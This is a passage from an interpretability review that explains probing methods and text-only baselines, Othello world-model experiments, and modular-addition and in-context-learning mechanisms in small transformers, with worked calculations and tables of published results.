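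Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each layer has 14,336 neurons that all write into a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. This doesn't prove that the stream holds more concepts than dimensions, because many neurons could write the same concept. Barez and colleagues, writing in the same month as Linsefors, still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

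### Spread and depth can vary separately

The argument about depth doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because both sides describe memorised material that involves many units. A model has to memorise the name John the Ripper, for example, because no general rule would produce it. The neuron that helps to supply "John" also helps to supply an unrelated fact about the Gospels, and Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons. This is a distributed code in the 1986 sense, but the two facts share only a name through that neuron.

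More general variables can have compact codes. For example, many different questions could use the state a city is in as an intermediate result, and Arora and colleagues found that variable in small sets of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study, examined seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. Contrary to the popular picture, it found that early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had seemingly dedicated neurons for higher-level features of the context.

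A single neuron can also become more abstract as a model trains. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. The neuron went from detecting a surface cue to detecting something closer to a meaning, without the coding becoming any more spread out.

In the residual stream, the number of units a variable occupies can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that researchers often find a concept behaves roughly like a direction, so that adding or removing one vector strengthens or suppresses it. The squares of the Othello board also have such directions. The toy system described earlier encoded a carry along (1, −1), across two numbers. If we rotate its activations by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to match, the carry moves entirely into the first number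 and every answer stays the same, so the system can't have gained or lost any understanding of addition.

The neurons behind some facts may well represent related concepts, which would make recalling those facts more than look-up. The evidence of depth would then be how those concepts relate to each other and how the model uses them, and counting the neurons doesn't measure either.

Merullo and colleagues linked memorisation to model structure by showing that removing specialised weights suppressed recitation. But they measured how many inputs rely on a component, whereas spread is how many components a single input relies on. These can differ widely. For example, a single unit that represents a carry would be used in thousands of two-digit sums, while a fact that depends on hundreds of neurons might answer only one question.

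Spread could still correlate with depth, even though neither requires the other. Comparing small and large models doesn't settle this, because in Gemma 3 the share of neurons in use falls with size while the number rises. A better test would take facts that one model states equally reliably and count how many neurons must be disrupted before it loses each one. Researchers would then ask questions that depend on each fact but don't repeat its wording. If the model consistently answered better on the more widely spread facts, after allowing for how often each appeared in training, the conclusion here would need revising. The evidence would be stronger still if a model forced to store a fact in fewer neurons could recite it but no longer reason from it. Without such results, the extra neurons may only be duplicate routes to the same answer, which protect recall from damage but add nothing to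 what the model can infer.

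## Probes, and how much of their score the text alone explains

Researchers who want to know whether an activation contains a particular piece of information usually train a probe. A probe can use every number in the activation at once, so they don't need to know how many units carry the information. A good score is hard to interpret, however. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined four well-known probing studies and found that simple classifiers given only the wording, and no activations, could match some of the published scores.

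### Training and scoring a probe

The toy system described earlier encoded the carry along the direction (1, −1). A researcher who didn't know this could label some activations "carry" or "no carry" and search for weights that separate the two groups. The researcher could then use those weights to predict whether any new sum has a carry. A linear probe on a language model works the same way, but each activation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's own weights.

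Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models 39,585 place names, one at a time, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. If *A* is the table of activations, with one row per place, and *Y* is the table of true coordinates, training finds the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

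The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents in its training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark then scored the probe on places they had kept out of training, using

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe that always guesses the average location scores about 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. For the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the linear probe scored 0.91 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.93, so a weighted sum of the activations predicts location nearly as well as the more flexible probe.

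For categories such as true and false, researchers often use logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability, and report accuracy on new examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also tried a simpler method. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as the probe's direction.

### Why a high score can mislead

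A probe is trained, so it may learn the task from its own examples instead of reading an answer that the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. Their probes used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a single label, picked at random from the same 45. Because these labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

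A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network, which was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the two tasks differ in kind. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best way to solve that task is to memorise each word's label. A control task therefore measures how much a probe can memorise about individual words, but it can miss other shortcuts.

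*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To account for this, the paper compares the probes with controls in which the labels are shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat these controls.

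A high score can also mislead if the answer can be predicted from the words alone. The usual check is to train a second probe on a baseline, such as the vector for each word before any layer processes it, and subtract its score from the first probe's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out a flaw in this check. Suppose an activation recorded the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love". Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on the activation would score worse than the baseline probe, even though the activation contained exactly the information that context adds.

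Their remedy is to train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together, then take the difference between their scores. This measures what the activation adds to the baseline, without a penalty for baseline information that the activation lacks. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this method showed that part-of-speech information from context lasts into deeper layers than the simple subtraction had suggested.

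A model may not use the information a probe finds, even when the text alone doesn't supply it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting information from BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated the process until no new linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words.

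Removing information about broad part-of-speech categories cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing as many random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing. But removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no reliable correlation with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

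In that experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The information may matter slightly when the word is hidden but not when it is visible. Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, adding their difference-of-averages direction moved the model's response to false statements 77% of the way towards its response to true ones. A logistic regression direction trained on the same statements moved it only 13%, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well.

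### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Subtracting a baseline shows how far a probe beats it, but not how far it could have beaten it. Garg's method supplies this missing scale. A researcher chooses a target *T*, some restricted information *O* that needs none of the computation under study, and the full input *I*. The floor is the best score anyone could get by predicting *T* from *O*, and the ceiling is the best score from *I*:

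floor = 1 − E[Var(*T*|*O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T*|*I*)] / Var(*T*)

Var(*T*) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(*T*|*O*)] is the average variance that remains for someone who knows *O*. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When a probe predicts categories, accuracy replaces *R*². Suppose a probe predicts the carry in two-digit addition with 80% accuracy. That is well above the 55% from always answering "no carry", which is right for 55 of the 100 pairs of last digits, but only slightly above the 75% from answering "carry" only when the first number's last digit is 6 or more. Both last digits together determine the carry, so the ceiling is 1 and *U* is (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20. This means the probe achieves a fifth of the possible improvement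 over using the first number's last digit alone.

Garg tested the method on small transformers that estimate an effect from several imaginary studies. The true effect varies between studies by a hidden amount, which the models must infer to weight the studies correctly. The probe's target was the total weight. Because the setting was artificial, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. When the studies became noisier, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the hidden amount. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while *U* barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in *R*² was not a sign that the model's representation had deteriorated.

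Headroom shrinks when the target hardly depends on anything hidden, which raises the floor towards the ceiling, or when the input reveals little about the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. In either case, even a probe of an excellent representation can't score far above the floor.

For language models, Garg computes the floor from the same text that the model received, reduced to a description such as counts of short letter sequences. In principle, this description contains about as much information as the text. The floor is limited because its classifier can learn only from the probe's training examples, so any probe score above it comes from the model's earlier training or its computation. Garg tried several linear and nonlinear classifiers and chose between them on separate data.

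Nobody can calculate the ceiling for most real text, so Garg sets it to 1. The values of *U* for language models are approximate, because this ceiling can make them too low and a weak text classifier can make them too high.

### Four published claims against a text-only floor

The table shows Garg's main results. Scores for places are *R*² and the rest are accuracies. Garg calculated *U* before rounding.

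| Target | Floor | Probe | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places, Llama-2 70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places, Llama-2 70B | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places, Llama-2 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
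| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The spelling of a place name reveals a surprising amount about where the place is, partly because some names in the data include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For both the world and the United States, the probes still close most of the gap between the score from spelling alone and a perfect score, so Llama-2 adds geographical information that the names lack.

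On New York, the largest model's score is not clearly above the floor, since it falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The smallest model scores only 0.22. The names often contain boroughs and numbers, and a larger model may just use those cues better. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested, from the largest model's relative success, that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Their own check supports the explanation from cues. When they left a whole borough out of training, the largest model's error on it was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

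**Othello.** In this game, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. Garg's floor uses who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never works out the flips. This is enough to classify 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for absolute colour gets 74%, and the moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is exactly 1:

*U* = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

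A negative score means that the probe did worse than a classifier given only the simple description of the moves. Part of the deficit arises because the floor's classifier was nonlinear and the probe was linear. With linear classifiers for both, *U* is still −0.07, and adding the activations to the placement features does not improve accuracy. A nonlinear probe reaches 0.89 and recovers 45% of the headroom.

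In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom, so the claim that the model's activations encode the board still stands. Experiments that alter the encoded board test whether the model uses it.

Marks and Tegmark probed for truth using simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Within most of their datasets, a text-only classifier does little better than guessing. On number comparisons, however, it scores 0.97 to 0.99, because a statement that begins "Ninety-six is larger than" is probably true whatever follows. A probe's success on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

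Moving the probe to a new topic removes that cue. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. A text-only classifier that learns from the same comparisons drops to 0.49, while the probe scores 0.97:

*U* = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

The probe might be detecting probable text instead of truth, since true translations are also more probable than false ones. Negated statements separate the two. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but the model assigns the highest probability to "France" as the continuation. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.96 to 0.99 on negated translations, where truth and probability are strongly opposed.

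However, a probe's success depends on the statements it was trained on. Probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities scored 0.75 on the negated versions in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.37 in the largest model, which is worse than guessing. These probes may have learned how closely a city and a country are associated.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that how well probes generalise also depends on the layer. Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they systematically reversed true and false on negated statements. They generalised well only in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to one subject. The evidence still supports the claim that some probes read a signal that carries over between simple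 factual topics and that the wording doesn't explain, which is narrower than the claim that the model has a single truth direction. Marks and Tegmark accept that this signal could reflect what people commonly believe.

**User attributes.** Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, reported that a Llama-2 chat model has an internal model of its user. They trained probes on conversations in which language models played the users, with instructions to make each conversation reflect an attribute such as gender. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98 on activations taken after a sentence beginning "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent for the other attributes.

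Garg's text-only classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98, and all of these probes scored within its confidence interval. Because the classifier's scores are so close to 1, a difference of one or two points can change *U* drastically, so comparing the raw scores is more useful. When the classifier was trained on conversations by one language model and tested on those by another, its score dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90. Part of what it had learned was the writing style of the model playing the user.

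Attention brings the rest of the conversation into the last position layer by layer, so probe accuracy would rise with depth even if the model were only gathering surface cues. The rise that Chen and colleagues reported therefore doesn't establish their claim that the probes detected more than the raw text.

They also tried their system with 19 real people and reported 78% accuracy after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. All 19 had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women. A program that always answered "adult, female, college-educated" would have averaged at least 82% on the same three attributes.

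### What a failed test shows

A probe score at or below the floor gives no evidence of anything beyond the restricted information, but the model may still have the representation. A researcher who tried only a linear probe for black and white on the Othello model might have concluded that the model doesn't track flips, yet a probe trained with different labels for the same board recovers nearly all of them.

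The test is uninformative for user attributes for a different reason. The role-played users made their age so obvious that a classifier that counted words could score 98%, and so could a model that had worked out the user's age from the conversation. Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out a user model. A better test would need conversations whose wording makes the attribute less obvious.

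Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, came closer to that by using real conversations from people who had reported their own characteristics. They kept each person's conversations together, so no one appeared in both the training and test data. Their probes generally beat guessing in some later layers, but still performed poorly. For Google's Gemma 3 12B on one collection of conversations, scores generally stayed below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. This is evidence against the idea that models can easily infer such details from any conversation. However, one conversation may contain very little information about a person's age or religion. In that case even a good probe would score low, so a low score is weak evidence about the model.

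### Choosing the floor

How good the Othello probe's score of 0.74 looks depends on the floor it is compared with. If the floor uses only the move number and the square's position, it is 0.62 and *U* is 0.33. Adding information about the last four moves raises the floor to 0.66 and lowers *U* to 0.24. Adding who placed each disc lowers *U* to −0.30. This last floor is the right one for testing whether the model tracks flips, because it includes everything about disc placement except the flips. Garg recommends choosing the floor before seeing the probe's score, and reporting several when no single choice is obvious.

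*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word embeddings as a floor for places, and this floor contains knowledge about the world. A static embedding is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, and it doesn't change with context. The average of the embeddings for the words in a place name predicted the place's coordinates with an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59, close to the spelling floor.

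Barenholtz then tried embeddings for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. These matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model, on coordinates, and the smallest Llama-2 on historical figures' years of death. Most of the language models' advantage over the word embeddings came from getting the right country or century. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain such results by proving that, under certain conditions, coordinates can be easy to read linearly from word co-occurrence statistics.

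The spelling floor and the Wikipedia floor test different claims. Llama-2 scores far above the spelling floor, so it has geographical knowledge that the letters of a name don't supply. Barenholtz's results suggest that much of this knowledge could consist of associations between words, without anything like a map. But the Wikipedia embeddings have an advantage, because the researcher has matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to infer which Paris the text means.

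A text-only baseline trained on too few labels can make a probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-counting classifier for toxic text scored 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000, where 0.5 is chance. A method using activations scored 0.97 at classifying text as positive or negative, while the word counter scored 0.83, partly because word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly.

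Other recent studies also compare probes with text-only classifiers, with mixed results. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) looked for signs that a model is telling users what they want to hear. For Gemma, a word-counting classifier scored within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes, on the same kind of scale. *Structured but Silent* (2026) studied which capabilities a user's request calls for, and included 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Its probes beat a word-counting classifier on these requests by 12 to 23 percentage points, and also beat classifiers that used short word sequences or a separate model's summary of each sentence.

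## Small models trained on known rules

When researchers generate training data from rules they know, they can compute every hidden variable exactly. They can then work out how well the best possible probe would score and what a model should output if one of its internal variables were different, neither of which is known for most real text. This lets them check whether the model's output changes as the rules require.

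### The board in the Othello model

A legal move in Othello must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves to train a network, so the transcripts contained no strategy. Before training, 93% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves, but almost none were afterwards.

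Probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the network tracks the board. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong after the seventh of the eight layers, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. Garg's nonlinear probe also did better than the text-only baseline.

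Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1. If the model encodes *m* along a direction, a linear probe can read it, but no weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates black discs from white ones.

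With player-relative labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly after the seventh layer. The network's attention patterns also fit the player-relative code. Some attention heads, which move information between positions, draw only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's.

A probe can't establish that the model uses its representation of the board, so both teams edited that representation. Li and colleagues chose one disc to flip in a partly played game. They adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output changed to the disc's new colour. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information from the original moves. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the legal moves that were missing and the illegal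 moves that were included.

On 1,000 boards that can arise in play, the edited model made an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a vector at each layer. They measured 0.10 errors after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one, compared with about 2.7 in both cases without the edit.

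These experiments meet the causal test for use, since the output changes as the edited content predicts. The results on unreachable boards also rule out a list of stored positions, because those boards appear in no training game. But they don't rule out local rules, such as one that favours a move if its square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the square after that holds the player's own. This rule depends on only three squares, so it works equally well on reachable and unreachable boards.

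### Local rules

The Othello network has to work out the board from the whole list of moves at once, whereas a person following a game from a transcript can update the board after every move. Each layer of the network receives only the results of earlier layers, so a board worked out in one layer can be used only in later ones. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60, and the network has eight.

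*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) followed up earlier evidence that the network does this with many independent local rules. One is the rule for moves at A4 mentioned earlier, in which a neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are already occupied. The rule doesn't depend on who owns those two discs, so it sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers correct. It applies only to that part of the board, so the same pattern elsewhere requires another neuron.

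Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how strongly its neuron fires, using the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had trees that explained more than 70% of the variation in their firing. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers substituted the trees' predictions for the neurons they described, but its performance fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

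Singh and colleagues ran a more precise test on pairs of patterns that make the same move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They disabled the neurons for the first pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, this happened in 7.7% of positions where only the first pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8% of positions where only the second did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the positions where only the first pattern applied, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must also support it.

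Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the model uses several mechanisms. From about the thirtieth move, the model often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. By then the board has few empty squares, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in these later positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

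The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 140,000 games from human championships, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarise a later study of this network by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. When two openings lead to the same board, the championship network may predict a next move after one and reject it after the other. If someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produces mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues infer that it probably memorised statistics of its training sequences. The network trained on random games has the same design but doesn't fail in this way.

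### How a board and local rules fit together

The model can represent a board and also rely on local rules. Representing the board means computing it as an intermediate variable and using it, and local rules can be how the model computes and reads that variable. Similarly, a network that adds numbers could work out the carry with a dozen shortcuts and still use it exactly as the method taught in school does.

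The order of events inside the network supports this combination. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (*When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, 2026) edited the network's internal board after each layer. The edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. The neurons that Singh and colleagues could describe best are in the sixth and seventh layers, where they detect patterns that make a move legal. So the network appears to assemble a board by its middle layers, partly with local rules, and then compute legal moves from it with more local rules.

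Singh and colleagues also fitted their trees to the board as decoded by probes, and these trees did about as well as those fitted to the true board. This is weak evidence that the neurons use the model's own representation of the board, because the probes reproduce the true board almost perfectly, and the edits are stronger evidence.

Brodjian and colleagues changed the rules to see when a model needs an internal representation of the board. In two of their games, a player can place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and in two, discs never flip. The table gives the results for linear probes and for edits along the probes' directions. A probe score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing each square's most common state, and 1 is perfect. The edit score runs from −1, where the output fits the original board, to 1, where it fits the edited one.

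| Game | Probe score | Edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | 0.82 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | 0.35 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 |

In the last game, every match fills the same checkerboard in a different order. A square's colour never varies, so the model doesn't need to represent colour separately from position. A probe can read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but editing the colour has no effect. Edits also fail in the third game, which is more puzzling because legal moves there do depend on colour. The experimenters also trained a separate network to write a whole activation for any given board, but in the third game this worked only when they fitted the network to a single step of the game. Failed edits along a probe's direction therefore don't prove that a model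 doesn't use the variable. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that simpler rules leave more ways to predict moves well without tracking the full board.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied networks that learn two games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip, so the same moves can lead to a different board than in standard Othello. Probes trained on standard Othello could edit the network's representation of the variant's board almost as well as probes trained on the variant. The network therefore uses a shared representation for both games.

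The model also has to distinguish the two games, and many openings are legal in both. Chawla and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit made up of the fourth-layer MLP, the fifth-layer MLP and one fifth-layer attention head. On ambiguous openings, they measured the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Moves legal only in standard Othello normally received 48% of that probability. Pushing the circuit one way raised the share to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%. Disabling the circuit only lowered the total probability on valid moves from 99.9% to 96.4%, so its effect is large only where the two games' legal moves differ.

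In another experiment, the second game had the same rules as standard Othello but scrambled names for the squares. Before rotation, the probe directions for the two games were no more alike than chance, with a similarity of 0.03 (1 means identical). After the rotation that best aligned them, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. The network's code for the board therefore has the same structure whichever tokens name the squares. This doesn't show that the network computes the board with a single general procedure, since many local rules could produce a shared code.

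In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello games. When trained on all the random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. A linear map could align the activations of different models with up to 99% accuracy, even without paired examples. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than the original probes that the models represent the board. However, they compared last-layer activations, which could be similar just because the models predict the same legal moves. Editing a model's representation of the board is a more direct test.

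Even if a model's internal board passes every test, the model may not be able to form new representations. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that a model may have a meaningful representation and reason with it, but distinguishes this from the ability to form new ones. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, yet only one might be able to draw a new map from reports about six differently connected places. Questions about the old map would not reveal this difference. Similarly, successful edits to an internal Othello board show what the trained network can do with that board, but not whether it could learn another game from a few examples.

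### Addition on a clock

Modular addition has a much more compact solution than Othello. The sum of two numbers with modulus *p* is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by *p*. With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this with a modulus of 113.

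This is the rotation method mentioned earlier. With a modulus of 5, it works like this for 3 + 4:

1. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The angle for 3 is 216 degrees and the angle for 4 is 288 degrees. Store each as a cosine and a sine, which gives (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4.
2. Add the angles by multiplying these values. Since cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, the new cosine is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81. Since sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*, the new sine is 0.59. These values belong to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2.
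3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the result. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn changes neither the sine nor the cosine. One circle is enough for a modulus of 5. With 113 numbers, however, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the runner-up would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles with different step sizes and adding up the scores. In the small example, a second circle with steps of 144 degrees gives these totals:

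| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 72 degrees | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Steps of 144 degrees | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied used five such circles. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of those right, but it failed on the rest until much later, when its accuracy on them jumped. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

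To see what happened in between, the study separated the rotation method from memorisation in the same weights. For every pair of inputs, the network gives each possible answer a score, and these scores can be split into waves that rise and fall as the inputs change. The rotation method uses only waves that depend on the sum of the inputs, at the five frequencies that match its circles. Memorised answers have no such regular pattern, so their scores are spread over many other waves.

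The restricted loss is the network's error when the experimenters keep only a constant and the five circles' waves. If this loss is low, the rotation method works on its own. The excluded loss is the network's error on the training sums when the experimenters delete only those waves. A low excluded loss means the network can answer these sums without the rotation method, so it must have memorised them.

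For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network was memorising, and the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss while the restricted loss stayed high. Over the next 8,000 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss fell as the rotation method developed alongside the memorised answers, but the network still did badly on unseen sums. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the last phase, as a training penalty on large weights removed the remaining memorised answers.

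For thousands of passes, the network contained a general mechanism that didn't show up in its test accuracy. The two losses revealed it, but calculating them required first identifying the five frequencies in the finished network, and nobody has a comparable list for most of what a large language model does.

### Memorising and generalising in context

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that networks can generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of the order that modular addition might suggest. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had 10 states, and each training sequence came from one of *K* chains. The model had to predict the next state without being told which chain the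 sequence came from.

There are four ways to do this, depending on what the model takes from the sequence and whether it relies on stored knowledge of the training chains:

| | From how common each state is | From which states follow which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict states in proportion to how often they have appeared | Find earlier occurrences of the current state and predict what followed them |
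| Memorising | Work out which training chain this is, then use its stored probabilities | Do the same, with better evidence about which chain it is |

Gibson and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the ideal predictions for each strategy. They also identified which connections mattered by replacing them one at a time with average values. All models began by predicting common states. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised the chains, while those trained on more abruptly switched to a generalising strategy based on which states follow which. For models trained on between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, long training eventually replaced this strategy with memorisation.

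Near the threshold of 94, the outcome could depend on chance. Among 64 models that differed only in their random seed, some developed the general circuit early and others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race in which the circuit that improves first receives more of the later training. When they made the general circuit slower to learn without changing the network's design, the threshold roughly doubled. We therefore can't always infer which mechanism a model has from its design and training data.

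Unlike pure look-up, the memorising circuit also averages information about pairs of neighbouring states into a single vector, which identifies the chain. When the experimenters replaced this vector in a sequence from one chain with the vector from another, the model predicted the next state using the second chain's probabilities. The circuit works on new sequences from the training chains, so it can't consist only of stored sequences and their continuations, but it fails on sequences from new chains. A circuit can therefore memorise its training chains and still use an internal variable to make predictions.

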